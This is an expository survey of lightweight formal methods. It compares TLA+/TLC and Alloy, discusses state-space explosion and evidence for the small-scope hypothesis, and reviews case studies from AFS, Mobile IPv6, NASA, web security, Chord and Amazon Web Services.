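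Now suppose the specifier describes the addition as a single step that both reads and writes the counter. There are only four states: neither process has finished, one has, the other has, or both have. The counter always ends at 2, and TLC reports no error. Neither model contains a logical error. If the program uses a processor instruction that adds to memory in one indivisible step, the four-state model is accurate. If the program loads the value, adds one and stores the result, only the 13-state model can reveal the lost addition. TLC cannot determine which of these the program does, so engineers need another check on the code, such as trace validation.

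### Safety and liveness

The claim "when both processes have finished, the counter is 2" is a safety property. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a finite run is enough to violate it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that both processes finish.

A specification with only safety properties can pass because a process gets stuck. Suppose the designer fixes the counter by making each process hold a lock from its read to its write, but forgets to have the process release the lock. The first process finishes and the second waits forever. The safety claim still holds because the two processes never both finish, but the liveness claim fails.

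TLC's default deadlock check could catch this case, because it reports an error for any state with no possible next step. But a program that ends normally also reaches such a state, so the user has a reason to switch the check off. Macedo and Cunha had to do so for their hotel model, which was meant to stop when it ran out of keys.

In TLA+, liveness checks must also account for stuttering, Lamport's term for steps in which nothing changes. Every specification in the usual form allows such steps. *Designing Software with Complex Configurations* (Cunha, 2024) repeats Lamport's example of a clock that shows only hours. If its specification required the hour to change at every step, a clock that also showed minutes would violate it, because most of that clock's steps change only the minutes. Allowing stuttering lets a more detailed model satisfy a less detailed one. But it also lets the counter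 stay at 0 forever with neither process moving, which violates the claim that both finish. The specifier has to add a fairness condition, which says that if a step remains possible, the system must eventually take one. With that condition, even the faulty counter passes the liveness check, because both processes finish, although the total is wrong.

To find a liveness violation, TLC looks for a run that can go on forever without the required event happening, such as a loop among the reachable states. This takes more work than checking states one at a time, and in Cunha's tests it often took several times as long.

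### State-space explosion

Thirteen states are few enough to draw on paper, but the number grows very fast as processes are added. In the two-step counter, each process is about to read, about to write, or done. Ten processes therefore have at least 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states, and twenty have at least 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. The private values and the counter add more states. Researchers call this growth state-space explosion, and it is the main obstacle for every tool in this section.

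The number of cases grows even faster for structures than for processes. One relation on n nodes has 2 to the power n² possible values, which is 512 for three nodes, 65,536 for four and more than 33 million for five. Jackson calculates that a small design with five such relations in a scope of 5 has about 10³⁷ states. Examining all of them at a billion a second would take many times the age of the universe.

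A SAT solver makes larger scopes practical to check, but the time needed still rises steeply with scope. Jackson's measurements from 2000 include times for a model of COM, Microsoft's system for combining software components. The Analyzer took 1 to 4 seconds to establish that no counterexample existed in a scope of 2, and 37 to 218 seconds in a scope of 3. In a scope of 4 the quickest case took 240 seconds, and he gives no upper figure. Computers and solvers have become far faster since, but each increase in scope still multiplies the number of cases by an enormous factor.

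Merging states that differ only in naming can greatly reduce the number of states to check. If the twenty processes are interchangeable, only the number at each stage matters, and there are 231 ways to divide twenty processes among three stages. The reduction is much smaller when the parts of a system are related to each other in different ways. Cunha modelled a protocol running on five computers, each connected to all the others, and about 3 million states remained even after TLC had merged the renamed copies.

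The other remedy for state explosion is to describe less of the system. Modeling each addition as one step reduces the number of states for twenty processes from more than 3.5 billion to 1,048,576, but it also removes the error from the model. Leaving out a log file that doesn't affect the counter is much safer. If the log could be in any of ten conditions, including it might multiply the number of states by ten and reveal nothing about the lost addition. Jackson and Wing had recommended partial models because complete ones cost too much to write. State explosion is another reason to use them, since a machine could not search a complete model of most systems.

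### The tools on the same problems

Macedo and Cunha's hotel example shows how the two original tools differed. The front desk has no connection to the door locks. Each lock accepts its current key or the next one in its series, and when a guest uses the newer key, the lock stops accepting the old one. If a guest checks out and keeps the key, that guest can still enter the room after a new guest checks in, until the new guest opens the door for the first time.

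Both tools found this error, but a user of either could have missed it. Alloy had no built-in notion of time then, so Macedo and Cunha had to model moments of time as objects and limit their number. With fewer than five moments, the Analyzer would have missed the error. TLC doesn't limit the length of a run, but it requires exact values for the system's constants. A user who specified exactly three rooms and three keys would also have missed the error, because each room needs a key at the start and none would be left for the guests. In Alloy, a scope of three means "at most three", so it includes the case of one room with three keys, where the error can occur.

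TLC was faster on small versions of the hotel, and Alloy was faster on larger ones. With up to four rooms, up to four guests and four keys, Alloy found the counterexample in less than a second, while TLC took 415 seconds. TLC spent much of that time generating the 18,960 starting states, one for each way of assigning the keys.

Alloy 6 reduces this difference. From about 2015, Cunha and colleagues in Portugal and France developed an extension that adds relations that can change during a run, primed names like those of TLA+, and words such as `always` and `eventually`. According to Cunha, Alloy's board chose the extension as the official version 6 in 2022. By default, Alloy 6 examines runs of up to ten steps. The user can also use an external model checker, such as nuXmv, to cover runs of any length, but only for structures within the scope. Such checkers are symbolic, meaning that they work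 with formulas that describe many states at once, whereas TLC visits states individually.

Cunha compared Alloy 6 with TLC on the Echo protocol. The protocol builds a spanning tree, which is a set of links that connects every computer in a network to a starting computer without loops. The starter sends an "explorer" message to its neighbours. When a computer receives its first explorer, it records the sender as its parent and sends explorers to its other neighbours. It replies to later explorers with an "echo", and sends an echo to its parent when all its other neighbours have answered. The protocol ends when the starter has received an echo from every neighbour.

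There are 16 different networks with at most four computers, counting the choice of starter and ignoring the computers' names. Cunha's TLA+ model failed on two of them. In one, computers a, b and c are all connected to each other, d is connected only to b, and a is the starter. The following run breaks the protocol. First b reads a's explorer and sends explorers to c and d. Then c reads b's explorer before a's, takes b as its parent and sends an explorer to a. Since a has no parent yet, it treats this as its first explorer, takes c as its parent and sends b another explorer. Now b and c answer a with echoes, and a concludes that the protocol has finished, even though d has not read anything and has no parent.

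Cunha thought a user choosing networks by hand would be very unlikely to pick these two. The error was in his model. The original paper mentions that the starter counts as already visited, but not in its description of the protocol. When he gave the starter a parent at the outset, the counterexamples disappeared. A programmer working from the same ambiguous description could have made the same mistake in code.

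He then timed both tools on the corrected model, covering all networks up to a given size:

| Largest network | Tree is correct: TLC | Tree is correct: Alloy 6 | Protocol finishes: TLC | Protocol finishes: Alloy 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 computers | A few seconds | A couple of seconds | A few seconds | About 20 minutes |
| 5 computers | About 13 minutes | About 1 minute | Just over 1 hour | No result in 1 hour |
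| 6 computers | Still listing networks after 1 hour | About 30 minutes | Still listing networks after 1 hour | No result in 1 hour |

TLC struggled with six computers because it had to work through more than 412 billion candidate networks, most of them invalid, to find the 531 that differ by more than renaming. A SAT solver avoids nearly all of these candidates. TLC did better on liveness, but Cunha concluded that neither tool checked it well enough for networks of a reasonable size. These results cover a single protocol and come from one of the designers of Alloy 6, though he is equally open about the figures that go against his own tool.

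TLA+ also has a symbolic checker, Apalache, which Igor Konnov and colleagues developed. It translates all runs up to a chosen length into constraints and passes them to a solver that can handle integers as well as yes/no variables. Suppose the shared counter may start at any integer, and the claim is that it ends two higher. TLC cannot list infinitely many starting values, but Apalache can leave the starting value unknown and use the solver to search for one that breaks the claim. The user has to declare the types of the variables, and a clean result normally covers only runs up to the chosen length, which is ten steps by default. That limit misses no errors in the two-process counter, which finishes in four steps.

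Apalache can also go beyond the limit if the user supplies a suitable invariant. For the counter with one-step additions, a good choice is "the counter equals its starting value plus the number of finished processes". The solver checks that this is true at the start, and that any step from a state where it is true leads to another such state. If both checks pass, the invariant holds after any number of steps. Floyd and Hoare used the same reasoning for loops. The user still has to find the invariant, and the number of processes remains fixed.

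Cunha recommends TLA+ and TLC for a handful of identical processes with intricate timing, and Alloy for a protocol that must work on every possible network. Alloy also has a built-in symbol for reachability, which he had to define in TLA+ with a recursive function.

### Where TLA+ departs from the 1996 recipe

Alloy follows Jackson and Wing's advice closely. Jackson kept the language free of features that would have made automatic analysis impractical. For example, a specifier can make a claim about every node, but the standard Analyzer can't handle a claim about every possible relation between nodes. Even this restricted language is undecidable, but the scope makes each check finite.

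TLA+ is much closer to the general mathematical notation that Jackson and Wing had warned against. It has no types, and its users can write about infinite sets, functions and sets of functions. Lamport designed it so that people could describe algorithms in ordinary mathematics, and the restrictions come from its checker, TLC. Because TLC has to compute each next state, the specification must give every variable's new value outright or choose it from a set that TLC can list. TLC also accepts only certain forms of temporal claim. Macedo and Cunha, for example, had to reword the rule that a guest who checks in enters the room immediately afterwards, because it involves three successive states and TLA+ can compare only two at a time.

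A TLA+ user may therefore write something meaningful that TLC rejects. Jackson and Wing foresaw this danger when they complained of languages designed without tools in mind. In practice, the problem seems modest for the systems that TLA+ users mostly describe. Cunha found TLC's rules sometimes frustrating but rarely a real limitation for concurrent and distributed algorithms. Automatic analysis evidently does not require a restricted language if users are willing to keep to the part that the tool can handle.

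TLA+ also has a proof system, TLAPS. Users write a proof in steps, and automatic provers check each step. This can establish results that no bounded search can. For example, TLC can check the one-step counter for two, three or four processes, but not for every number of processes. A short proof covers them all. The counter and the number of finished processes both start at 0, and each step adds one to both, so they are always equal. When all N processes have finished, the counter is N.

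Jackson and Wing wanted to spare projects the effort of such proofs, and a team using TLA+ can avoid it by running TLC without the proof system. If the team later needs a proof, it can start from the specification it has already checked. For the most safety-critical applications, Cunha recommends first removing errors with a tool like TLC or Alloy, then attempting the full proof only when there is good reason to think the design is correct.

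## Do small cases reveal most errors?

Alloy's check of the ring design passed at a scope of 3 and failed at 4. In *Software Abstractions*, Jackson writes that "most bugs have small counterexamples", a belief he called the small-scope hypothesis. Bounded checking would be of little use if most errors instead lay just beyond the scope that a team could feasibly check.

Under the hypothesis, a false claim will probably fail in some small case. A claim that holds in every small case can still be false, as the ring shows. Jackson put no number on "most" or "small", so a single error that needs a large case doesn't refute him. Researchers can only measure the share of errors that show up at each scope.

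Testers use a version of the hypothesis in which they can find a high proportion of a program's bugs by running it on every input within some small scope. University of Maryland lecture slides quote this version from *Evaluating the "Small Scope Hypothesis"*, a 2002 draft by Andoni, Daniliuc, Khurshid and Marinov. The draft adds that, if so, testing every small input works better than testing fewer inputs from a larger scope. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the second.

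### Planted errors

The same four researchers, including Marinov and Andoni, worked with Martin Rinard on a fuller version of their experiment, published in 2003 as *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures*. They used ten data structures written in Java, including search trees, heaps and the linked list from Java's standard library. A tool made between 205 and 297 faulty copies of each, 2,595 in all. Each copy, called a mutant, contained one small change, such as `<` to `<=` or one variable in place of another.

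A second tool, Korat, generated every legal input within a scope, leaving out copies that differed only in naming. For a search tree, a scope of 3 means at most three nodes and three possible values. There are 15 such trees and three values to remove from each, which gives 45 inputs for the removal routine. The tests caught a mutant if it gave a different result from the original program, damaged the data structure, ran out of memory or took far too long. For four of the structures, they caught these shares of the mutants:

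| Scope | Linked list | Search tree | Red-black tree | Fibonacci heap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.2% | 26.1% | 5.5% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 69.9% | 28.7% | 44.1% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 79.8% | 61.1% | 75.1% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 92.6% | 78.2% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 89.8% | not run |
| 7 | 99.6% | 99.3% | 89.8% | not run |

On all ten structures, the tests caught at least 89% of the mutants at the largest scope. Some mutants cannot be caught because the change does not affect what the program does. Marinov and colleagues inspected some of the Fibonacci heap's surviving mutants and found that all of them were of this kind. They could not be sure about the red-black tree, although its survivors also passed the tests at scope 8. On five of the ten structures, the tests were still catching new mutants at the largest scope, so larger inputs might have caught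 more.

One mutant of the search tree shows how testing at a small scope can miss an error. To remove a node with two children, the routine replaces its value with the largest value in the left subtree, which it finds by stepping right repeatedly. In the mutant, every step starts again from the same place. The mutant behaves like the original if the loop needs at most one step, but runs forever if it needs a second. That takes six nodes: the node to remove, its right child and a chain of four on the left. (Marinov and colleagues say five, but the code they print needs six, and their tests caught the last of the search-tree mutants at scope 6.) Inputs with five nodes already run every line of the code, so a tester who stopped at full line coverage would have missed the error.

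For each structure, the team also compared the full set of inputs from the second-largest scope with an equally large random sample from the largest scope. The full set caught more mutants on five structures, the random sample caught more on two, and they tied on three. But the full set never led by more than one percentage point, while the random sample led by about five points on the Fibonacci heap and two on another structure. On these figures, the two strategies are about equally good.

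Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues repeated the experiment on 20 answer-set programs in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (2012). In answer-set programming, the programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds the solutions. For a program that colours graphs, where the scope counts nodes and colours together, the tests caught 22% of the mutants at scope 2, 43% at scope 3 and 95% at scope 4. For a program that finds knight's tours of a chessboard, they caught none at scope 5 and 77% at scope 6. Oetsch and colleagues concluded that small scopes were enough to catch every mutant that any input could catch. Some of their figures leave this uncertain. For a program that extracts information from text, the rate had just risen from 47% to 75% when they stopped at scope 13.

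Both experiments planted single slips in programs that otherwise worked. Designers also make other errors, such as forgetting a whole case, and these may take larger inputs to reveal. There is some evidence from real errors, though. Before the experiment, exhaustive testing had revealed errors in one of the ten Java programs, part of a system for finding services on a network. Marinov (2004), in *Automatic Testing of Software with Structurally Complex Inputs*, also found faults in production software with this method.

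### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly support the hypothesis, but each measures something slightly different. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) describes a tool that generates examples to help a user choose between candidate specifications. On 28 problems with 16 candidates each, raising the scope from 3 to 7 did not reduce the number of examples the user needed, so a scope of 3 was close to ideal for keeping that number low. Some candidates could still differ only in larger cases.

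*Random Generation of Small Quantitative Automata for Algorithm Debugging* (2026) reports on errors in IMITATOR, a model checker for systems with clocks. The researchers fed it small random models and looked for contradictory answers. Five of their seven experiments found an error, and they shrank each counterexample to between two and five locations, the basic states of such a model. One error took about 68,000 random models on average to find, although its shrunken counterexample had only five locations. Small counterexamples can therefore be very rare, which is a reason to search a small scope completely instead of sampling it. The experiments tried only small models, so they could not have found errors that need large ones.

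*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) tests a related idea with its own checker for tensor programs, which compute large arrays of numbers. The hypothesis is that an error in such a program affects most positions in the output, so checking a few positions should reveal it. Of the 226 bugs found by checking individual positions, all but 13 appeared at every position sampled. The two rarest appeared at roughly three and one in every thousand positions, respectively. The checker's search found them after 32 and 1,289 positions, while checking positions in order had not found them after 668 and 9,083. The hypothesis concerns where an error appears, not how large the case must be, but the exceptions also show that a few errors can be very hard to find even when most are easy.

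### Failures in the field

Ding Yuan and colleagues, in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), studied 198 randomly sampled user reports of failures in five distributed systems: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, MapReduce and Redis. Three computers were enough to produce 98% of the failures, and about 90% needed no more than three input events, such as a user's request or a computer going down. *MET* (2022), which describes a way to check data types replicated across several servers, cites the 98% figure as a reason to model only a few servers.

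Shan Lu and colleagues did something similar in *Learning from Mistakes* (2008) for concurrency bugs, which depend on the order in which threads run. (Threads are sequences of instructions that a program runs side by side.) They examined 105 such bugs from MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice. Of these, 96% involved at most two threads, and 92% were certain to appear if a particular set of at most four memory accesses happened in a certain order. The lost addition in the shared counter fits both limits, since it involves two processes that each read once and write once.

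These are real errors in widely used software, which makes them better evidence than mutants. But both samples contain only errors that somebody noticed, reported and explained. An error that needs forty machines and an unusual order of events is less likely to be among them. Suppose a system has 100 errors that need at most three machines and 100 that need many more, and that developers diagnose 50 of the first group and one of the second. Their bug database then contains 51 errors, of which 98% need at most three machines, even though half of the errors in the system need more.

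Nobody knows whether real systems are like this. The bias matters little to a team that wants fewer complaints from users, because users don't complain about errors they haven't noticed. It matters more to a team that expects attackers or plans to run the system on ten times as many machines.

The two studies also measure only some aspects of a case's size. A failure that occurs on three computers may still require a full disk or a month without a restart. Both studies also examine running code, where many errors are programming slips that a design model would never contain.

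### Large numbers and long runs

University of Washington lecture slides list three limits that bounded checkers place on a program: the number of objects, the length of the run and the number of bits in an integer. A checker can miss errors that occur only beyond these limits.

Binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be, is a famous example. Many versions calculated the midpoint as (low + high) / 2. A 32-bit integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647, so for a list of more than about 1.07 billion elements the sum can overflow and become negative. Joshua Bloch of Google reported in 2006 that Java's standard library had contained this error for about nine years. Jackson (2008) cited it in a talk to show how abstraction can lead a checker to confirm something false. A model that uses mathematical integers has no overflow at any scope.

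No checker will try every list of a billion elements, but a modeller can shrink the integers along with the list. Four-bit integers run from −8 to 7, so a list of five elements is enough to expose the error, because a binary search for the last element eventually adds the indices 4 and 4 and gets −8. The error therefore has a small counterexample only if the modeller thinks to scale down the integers.

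Other errors involve few components but appear only after many steps. Suppose two computers number their messages with 16 bits. The count returns to 0 after 65,536 messages, and the receiver mistakes a new message for an old one. A check of runs of up to ten steps, the default in Alloy 6 and Apalache, would miss this error. It would also have missed an error in Amazon's DynamoDB database whose shortest counterexample had 35 steps. Bosque's *Compactly Solvable Languages* (2025), a post from a programming-language project, argues that most bug reports involve small inputs, and that model checkers miss many simple bugs because they cover all short executions instead of all small inputs.

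Programmers who use bounded model checkers on code often choose very small limits. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (2026) reports that they set explicit loop bounds in 54% of the verification set-ups it examined, and that the median of the largest bound was two. A check with such a small bound misses errors that appear only on later passes through the loop.

### When a bounded check is a proof

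A bounded check is also a proof if any error would appear within the bound. If a loop can never run more than twice, checking two passes covers every possible run of the loop, and some tools can confirm that limit. For other systems, the user needs a small-model theorem, which is a mathematical argument that any large counterexample contains a small one.

The file-sharing service offers a simple case. Suppose the specification has two rules: every user who may edit a folder may also read it, and no guest may edit a folder. The claim to check is that no guest may read a folder. Imagine a counterexample with a thousand users and a thousand folders. It must include at least one guest who may read at least one folder. Keep those two and delete everything else. Both rules still hold, because a rule about every user can't become false when users disappear, and the claim still fails. So if there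 is any counterexample, there is one with a single user and a single folder, and a check of that size settles the matter. (Here it finds a counterexample, since nothing stops a guest from reading without editing.)

The argument fails for the ring, where every node must have a successor. Deleting nodes may remove the successor of a node that remains. Keeping that successor requires keeping its own successor, and so on around the ring.

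A cutoff theorem does the same for the number of processes. It gives a size, called the cutoff, such that a system that is correct at every size up to the cutoff is also correct at every larger size. Emerson and Namjoshi proved in 1995 that for rings of identical processes that pass around a token carrying no data, the cutoff is between two and five processes, depending on the form of the claim. *MET* mentions a similar theorem for a family of consensus algorithms, which computers use to agree on a value. That theorem covers settings where messages may be late and computers may stop but never send false information.

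No general method can calculate a cutoff for every system. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that no procedure can always decide whether a family of finite systems is correct at every size. The idea is to build the family from an arbitrary program. The system of size n runs the program for n steps and raises an alarm if the program has halted by then. A model checker can check any one size, but every size is free of alarms only if the program never halts. Anyone who could calculate the cutoff could find out whether the program halts by checking only the sizes up to the cutoff, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program.

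The same construction shows how late an error can appear. Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered a Turing machine with only five states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before halting. A family of systems built from it would pass at every size up to 47,176,869 and fail at the next. Nobody designs a storage system like this, but the example shows that no scope is large enough for all systems with short descriptions.

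Oetsch and colleagues proved a related result for logic programs. No procedure can always decide, for a given program and scope, whether passing every test in that scope guarantees that the program is correct. This holds even for a very simple class of logic programs.

Without a cutoff theorem, an engineer can still use small cases to help with a proof. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) describes a tool that looks for an invariant on a small instance of a protocol. The TLA+ proof system then tries to prove that invariant for every size. The tool found an invariant for a lock service using two servers and two clients, and the proof system completed all four parts of the proof without help. For a protocol in which several databases agree to commit a transaction, the proof system completed 68 of 70 parts, leaving two for a person. In these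 cases, the conclusion about larger systems is justified by the proof rather than by the check of the small instance.

### What a clean check is worth

A clean check settles only the cases within its limits. An engineer's confidence about larger cases depends on how likely an error was to begin with and how likely the check was to catch it. Let p be the probability, before the check, that the design has an error, and c the probability that a check at this scope would catch it. The probability that an error remains after a clean check is

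p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

Suppose the check would catch 90% of faulty designs. If nine designs in ten are faulty at this stage, a design that passes still has a 47% chance of containing an error. If only two in ten are faulty, the chance is about 2.4%. If most specifications contain errors, as Jackson and Wing thought, a first clean check is a weak reason to trust the design. A clean check is stronger evidence after the team has found and corrected several errors, provided the corrections did not introduce new ones.

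Nobody knows c for a new design, and the experiments with mutants suggest that it varies widely. At scope 3, the tests caught 99.6% of the errors in a linked list and 61% in a red-black tree. A team that raises the scope until it finds nothing new may stop too early. In one of Oetsch and colleagues' programs, which dealt with leaks in a hydraulic system, the tests caught 65% of the mutants at both scope 4 and scope 5, then 78% at scope 6.

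Choosing the scope from the structure of the design is safer. Oetsch and colleagues suggest starting with the number of constants in the program plus the largest number of variables in any one rule, and they found that their programs needed at most a few more. Similar reasoning applies to distributed systems. A database that needs a majority of its computers to continue can survive one crash with three computers and two with five. If the design is supposed to survive two crashes, a check with three computers can't show whether it does, however many steps the check covers.

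## What did partial specifications find in real designs?

A year before she and Jackson published their article, Wing and an undergraduate tried model checking on working software. They found an error in the property they were checking but none in the design. Later, Pamela Zave refuted published claims that a well-known network protocol was correct, and Amazon engineers found an error that could have lost customers' data. Most of these findings are well supported, but they come from people who chose to publish, so they don't show how often such work is worthwhile.

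### The Andrew File System

A distributed file system keeps files on servers, and each client computer keeps local copies of the files it uses. When one client changes a file, the other copies become out of date. In *Model Checking Software Systems*, Wing and Vaziri-Farahani (1995) checked three protocols that deal with this problem, two from the Andrew File System and one from the related system Coda. They checked whether, whenever a client treats its copy as current, the server responsible for the file also treats that copy as current.

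The model left out nearly everything else. It had one server, at most two clients, and one file, whose contents were not represented. A yes/no variable replaced the timestamps that determine which copy is newest, and a crashed computer and a broken connection were treated as the same failure. The two Andrew protocols had 26 and 7,776 reachable states, the Coda protocol had 43,684, and the model checker SMV needed less than a second for each. Vaziri-Farahani did the work for her undergraduate honours thesis, which she and her co-author took as a sign that people can learn the method easily.

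SMV did report a violation in the second Andrew protocol, in which the server must notify each client when a file changes. When one client updates the file, the server immediately stops treating the other client's copy as current, but the other client keeps treating it as current until the notification arrives. Wing and Vaziri-Farahani attributed the violation to the property, which ignored message delay. After they changed the property to allow one step of delay, the protocol satisfied it.

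That single step represents an interval that could last more than ten minutes in Coda, where clients and servers probed each other every 10 minutes and allowed 15 seconds for a reply. Throughout that interval, a failure could go unnoticed and a client could trust an outdated copy. The check can't show whether such a long delay is acceptable.

Wing and Vaziri-Farahani argued that their result covers any number of clients, servers and files, because the property is a separate claim about each combination of client, server and file. But a real client shares its server with many others, so the argument works only if those other clients can't cause any behavior that the model leaves out. Wing and Vaziri-Farahani agreed that the argument needed further formal justification. The clean result was also unsurprising, because the second Andrew protocol had been in use since 1985 and Wing and others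 had already proved properties of all three protocols by hand.

### Mobile IPv6

A design still in draft was a better test. Mobile IPv6 is an Internet standard for delivering messages to a laptop after it moves to another network. In the June 1996 draft, the laptop sent its new location to its previous router, which then forwarded its messages. In *A Nitpick Analysis of Mobile IPv6*, Jackson, Ng and Wing (1997) asked whether messages could ever be forwarded in a circle.

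The model had a single mobile computer and two operations, in which the computer arrives at a new router or a router receives an update. It included a clock, because forwarding entries expire. It left out the paths that messages take through the network. It also left out the rule a full router uses to choose which entry to discard, and instead let any router discard any entry at any time, which covers every possible rule. The specification took fewer than a hundred lines.

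Nitpick found a forwarding loop between two routers. The laptop leaves router P for router Q and notifies P, which starts forwarding messages for the laptop to Q. The laptop then returns to P and notifies Q, which starts forwarding them to P. Because the draft gave the laptop no way to make P stop forwarding, a message for the laptop goes back and forth between P and Q, even though the laptop is at P, until one of the two forwarding entries expires.

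The earlier version of the protocol, for IPv4, had included the missing message. The designers of the new version apparently left it out to reduce traffic. One of them, Johnson, agreed that the draft's imprecise wording allowed the flaw, and a change of wording in the 1997 version suggested a fix.

Jackson and colleagues chose a scope of three routers, one message and three points in time. With only two points in time, every forwarding entry would have expired as soon as the clock advanced, so no circle could have formed. Nitpick would have reported no error because the scope was too small, regardless of the design.

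They also had to check whether the counterexample could really occur. Nitpick considered every circle-free state within the scope, including any that the protocol could never reach from its starting state, and looked for a single step that created a circle. A counterexample could therefore be a false alarm. The history of the laptop's return to P showed that this one was real.

A second specification tested whether the updates in transit could describe a circle, and Nitpick found no counterexample. This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that sending a new update immediately invalidates all older ones for the same laptop. Each laptop then has at most one valid update at a time, so no circle can form. Real computers have to work out which updates are old from sequence numbers and expiry times, and the model did not include this step.

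### Fault protection on spacecraft

NASA's researchers applied the method to English-language requirements that kept changing while they worked. Easterbrook, Lutz and colleagues describe three studies in *Experiences Using Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling*, two on the International Space Station and one on the Cassini space probe. All three concerned fault protection software, which detects failing equipment and responds, for example by switching to a backup. NASA's inspections were finding seven times as many defects in requirements as in code. Engineers could not rely on testing to catch the remaining defects, because the schedule did not allow them to test all the station's computers together before astronauts assembled it in orbit.

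In the first study, the researchers modelled a 53-step flowchart of how the station should handle faults, along with the main written requirements. They used the theorem prover PVS to prove 14 claims, most of them routine consistency checks. One claim was that some level of the system would always recover from a failure. Easterbrook and colleagues did not think it very profound, but they discovered several missing assumptions while proving it. For example, the steps had to happen in a certain order, although the documents told readers not to infer any order. The study modelled only part of the system but relied on proof instead of an automatic search, much like AMD's work on division.

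The second study concerned the computers on the station's main command and control bus. Easterbrook and Callahan (1997), in *Formal Methods for V&V of partial specifications*, took one requirement from this part of the system, a long sentence full of "and" and "or", and asked four people to turn it into a table of conditions. All four had experience with such tables and two were experts on the system, but each produced a different table. The team then discussed the differences one at a time and worked out a fifth table, different from the other four, that they thought was probably right.

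They then combined six requirements into one large table and used an automatic tool to check whether any situation called for two conflicting responses. Every pair of failure types overlapped, because the original design performed its checks in a fixed order and whoever wrote the requirements had left that order out. The team already knew about this serious defect and had reported it. While the team was finishing the analysis, the developers issued a new draft, partly in response to the team's earlier comments, that corrected the problem and removed at least half of the conditions in the table.

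The automatic check therefore contributed almost nothing, partly because the team had waited for a full release of the tool. People found the useful errors while writing the tables, as they had in the Space Shuttle study, which again suggests that Jackson and Wing undervalued writing a specification. But the team's experience with theorem proving supports Jackson and Wing's preference for counterexamples. Easterbrook and Callahan had first tried PVS but gave it up because finding out why a proof had failed took too long.

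They were also unsure that their model matched the document. If four experienced readers can produce four different tables, the model a tool checks may be based on a misreading. The team recorded its assumptions so that the developers could confirm them, but had to redo much of the translation for each new draft.

The published version of the three studies, *Experiences Using Lightweight Formal Methods for Requirements Modeling* (1998), concludes that the benefits of early modelling outweighed the effort of maintaining several descriptions. The earlier version called the modelling "cost effective" in all three cases, whereas the published abstract says only that the modelling enhanced the existing checks.

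Two other aerospace projects from this period used models of selected parts. *Validating Requirements for Fault Tolerant Systems Using Model Checking* reports removing irrelevant detail from a model of a spacecraft controller until a tool could search every remaining state. In *Model Checking Large Software Specifications*, Chan, Anderson and colleagues (1998) translated part of the requirements for TCAS II, an aircraft collision avoidance system, and used SMV to analyse several of its properties.

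### Web security

Counterexample search suits security because an attack is a counterexample to the claim that a system is secure. In *Towards a Formal Foundation of Web Security* (2010), Devdatta Akhawe, Adam Barth and colleagues built an Alloy model of the web that included browsers, servers, cookies, redirects and attackers of several strengths. They modelled how these parts should interact, not the code of any particular browser. They examined five security mechanisms and found two known vulnerabilities and three new ones.

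One new vulnerability was in a draft of HTML5, the language of web pages. The draft let a form send a request to delete a file, but only to the site the form came from. A server may answer a request by redirecting the browser to another address. Each rule was reasonable on its own, but together they let a malicious page send a delete request to its own server, which would redirect it to someone else's. Akhawe and colleagues recommended that browsers refuse to follow such redirects.

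The two known vulnerabilities also show that the model contained enough detail to reproduce real attacks, so a clean result from it would be stronger evidence than one from an untested model.

### Chord

Chord is a protocol for finding data on a large, changing collection of computers with no central index. Ion Stoica, Robert Morris and colleagues introduced it in 2001, and it became one of the most cited designs in networking. They listed provable correctness among its distinguishing features.

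Each computer has a number, and the numbers form a circle. Each item of data also has a number and belongs to the first computer at or after it on the circle. Every computer keeps a short list of its successors, the computers that follow it. When computers join or fail, the others repair these lists. Correctness means that if the joins and failures stop, the repairs eventually restore a single ring that contains every computer in the right order.

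The ring can't repair some kinds of damage. Suppose three computers numbered 10, 20 and 30 end up in the wrong order, with 10 pointing to 30, 30 to 20, and 20 back to 10. To repair the ring, each computer asks its successor which computer comes before the successor, and adopts that computer as its new successor if it lies between the two. Here each computer gets its own number back, so nothing changes. The ring stays in the wrong order forever, and computers look for the same data in different places. Item 15 should be on computer 20, and computer 30 looks for it there, but computer 10 looks for it on computer 30. Two separate rings can't rejoin either, because no computer in one has a pointer to any computer in the other.

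The protocol must therefore never reach such a state. Zave, then at AT&T, modelled the ring repairs in Alloy. She left out the stored data and the shortcuts that Chord uses to speed up searches, since the ring has to be correct without them. She reported in *Using Lightweight Modeling to Understand Chord* (2012) that no published version of the protocol was correct under its designers' assumptions about failures, and that none of the seven properties they had claimed as invariants was invariant.

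The designers had offered proofs that no machine had checked, and experts had studied the protocol for about ten years. An automatic search of small networks was enough to disprove the claims. This result strongly supports Jackson and Wing's argument that finding errors should come before attempting proofs.

Zave published a corrected version several years later in *Reasoning about Identifier Spaces* (2017). Among other changes, the network must start with more computers than each one keeps in its list of successors. If each keeps two, the network must start with at least three, while the original could start with one. She also found an invariant strong enough to prove the new version correct, which she did in two ways, with an informal argument for networks of any size and an automatic Alloy check for networks up to a fixed size.

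### Amazon Web Services

Zave's work on Chord helped to bring formal methods to Amazon. Chris Newcombe, an engineer there, read about it and tried Alloy on an algorithm of his own. He decided that Alloy was not expressive enough for many of Amazon's problems and turned to TLA+. In *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, Newcombe, Tim Rath and colleagues (2015) reported that engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems since 2011 and that it had added significant value every time. Engineers at all levels had learned it from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some in their own time.

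The article gives details of six specifications. Several are in PlusCal, a notation closer to ordinary programming that a tool translates into TLA+.

| System | Part specified | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Low-level network algorithm | 804 | Two errors, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 | Moving data between machines | 645 | One error, and another in the first proposed fix |
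| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 | Three errors |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 | Three errors |
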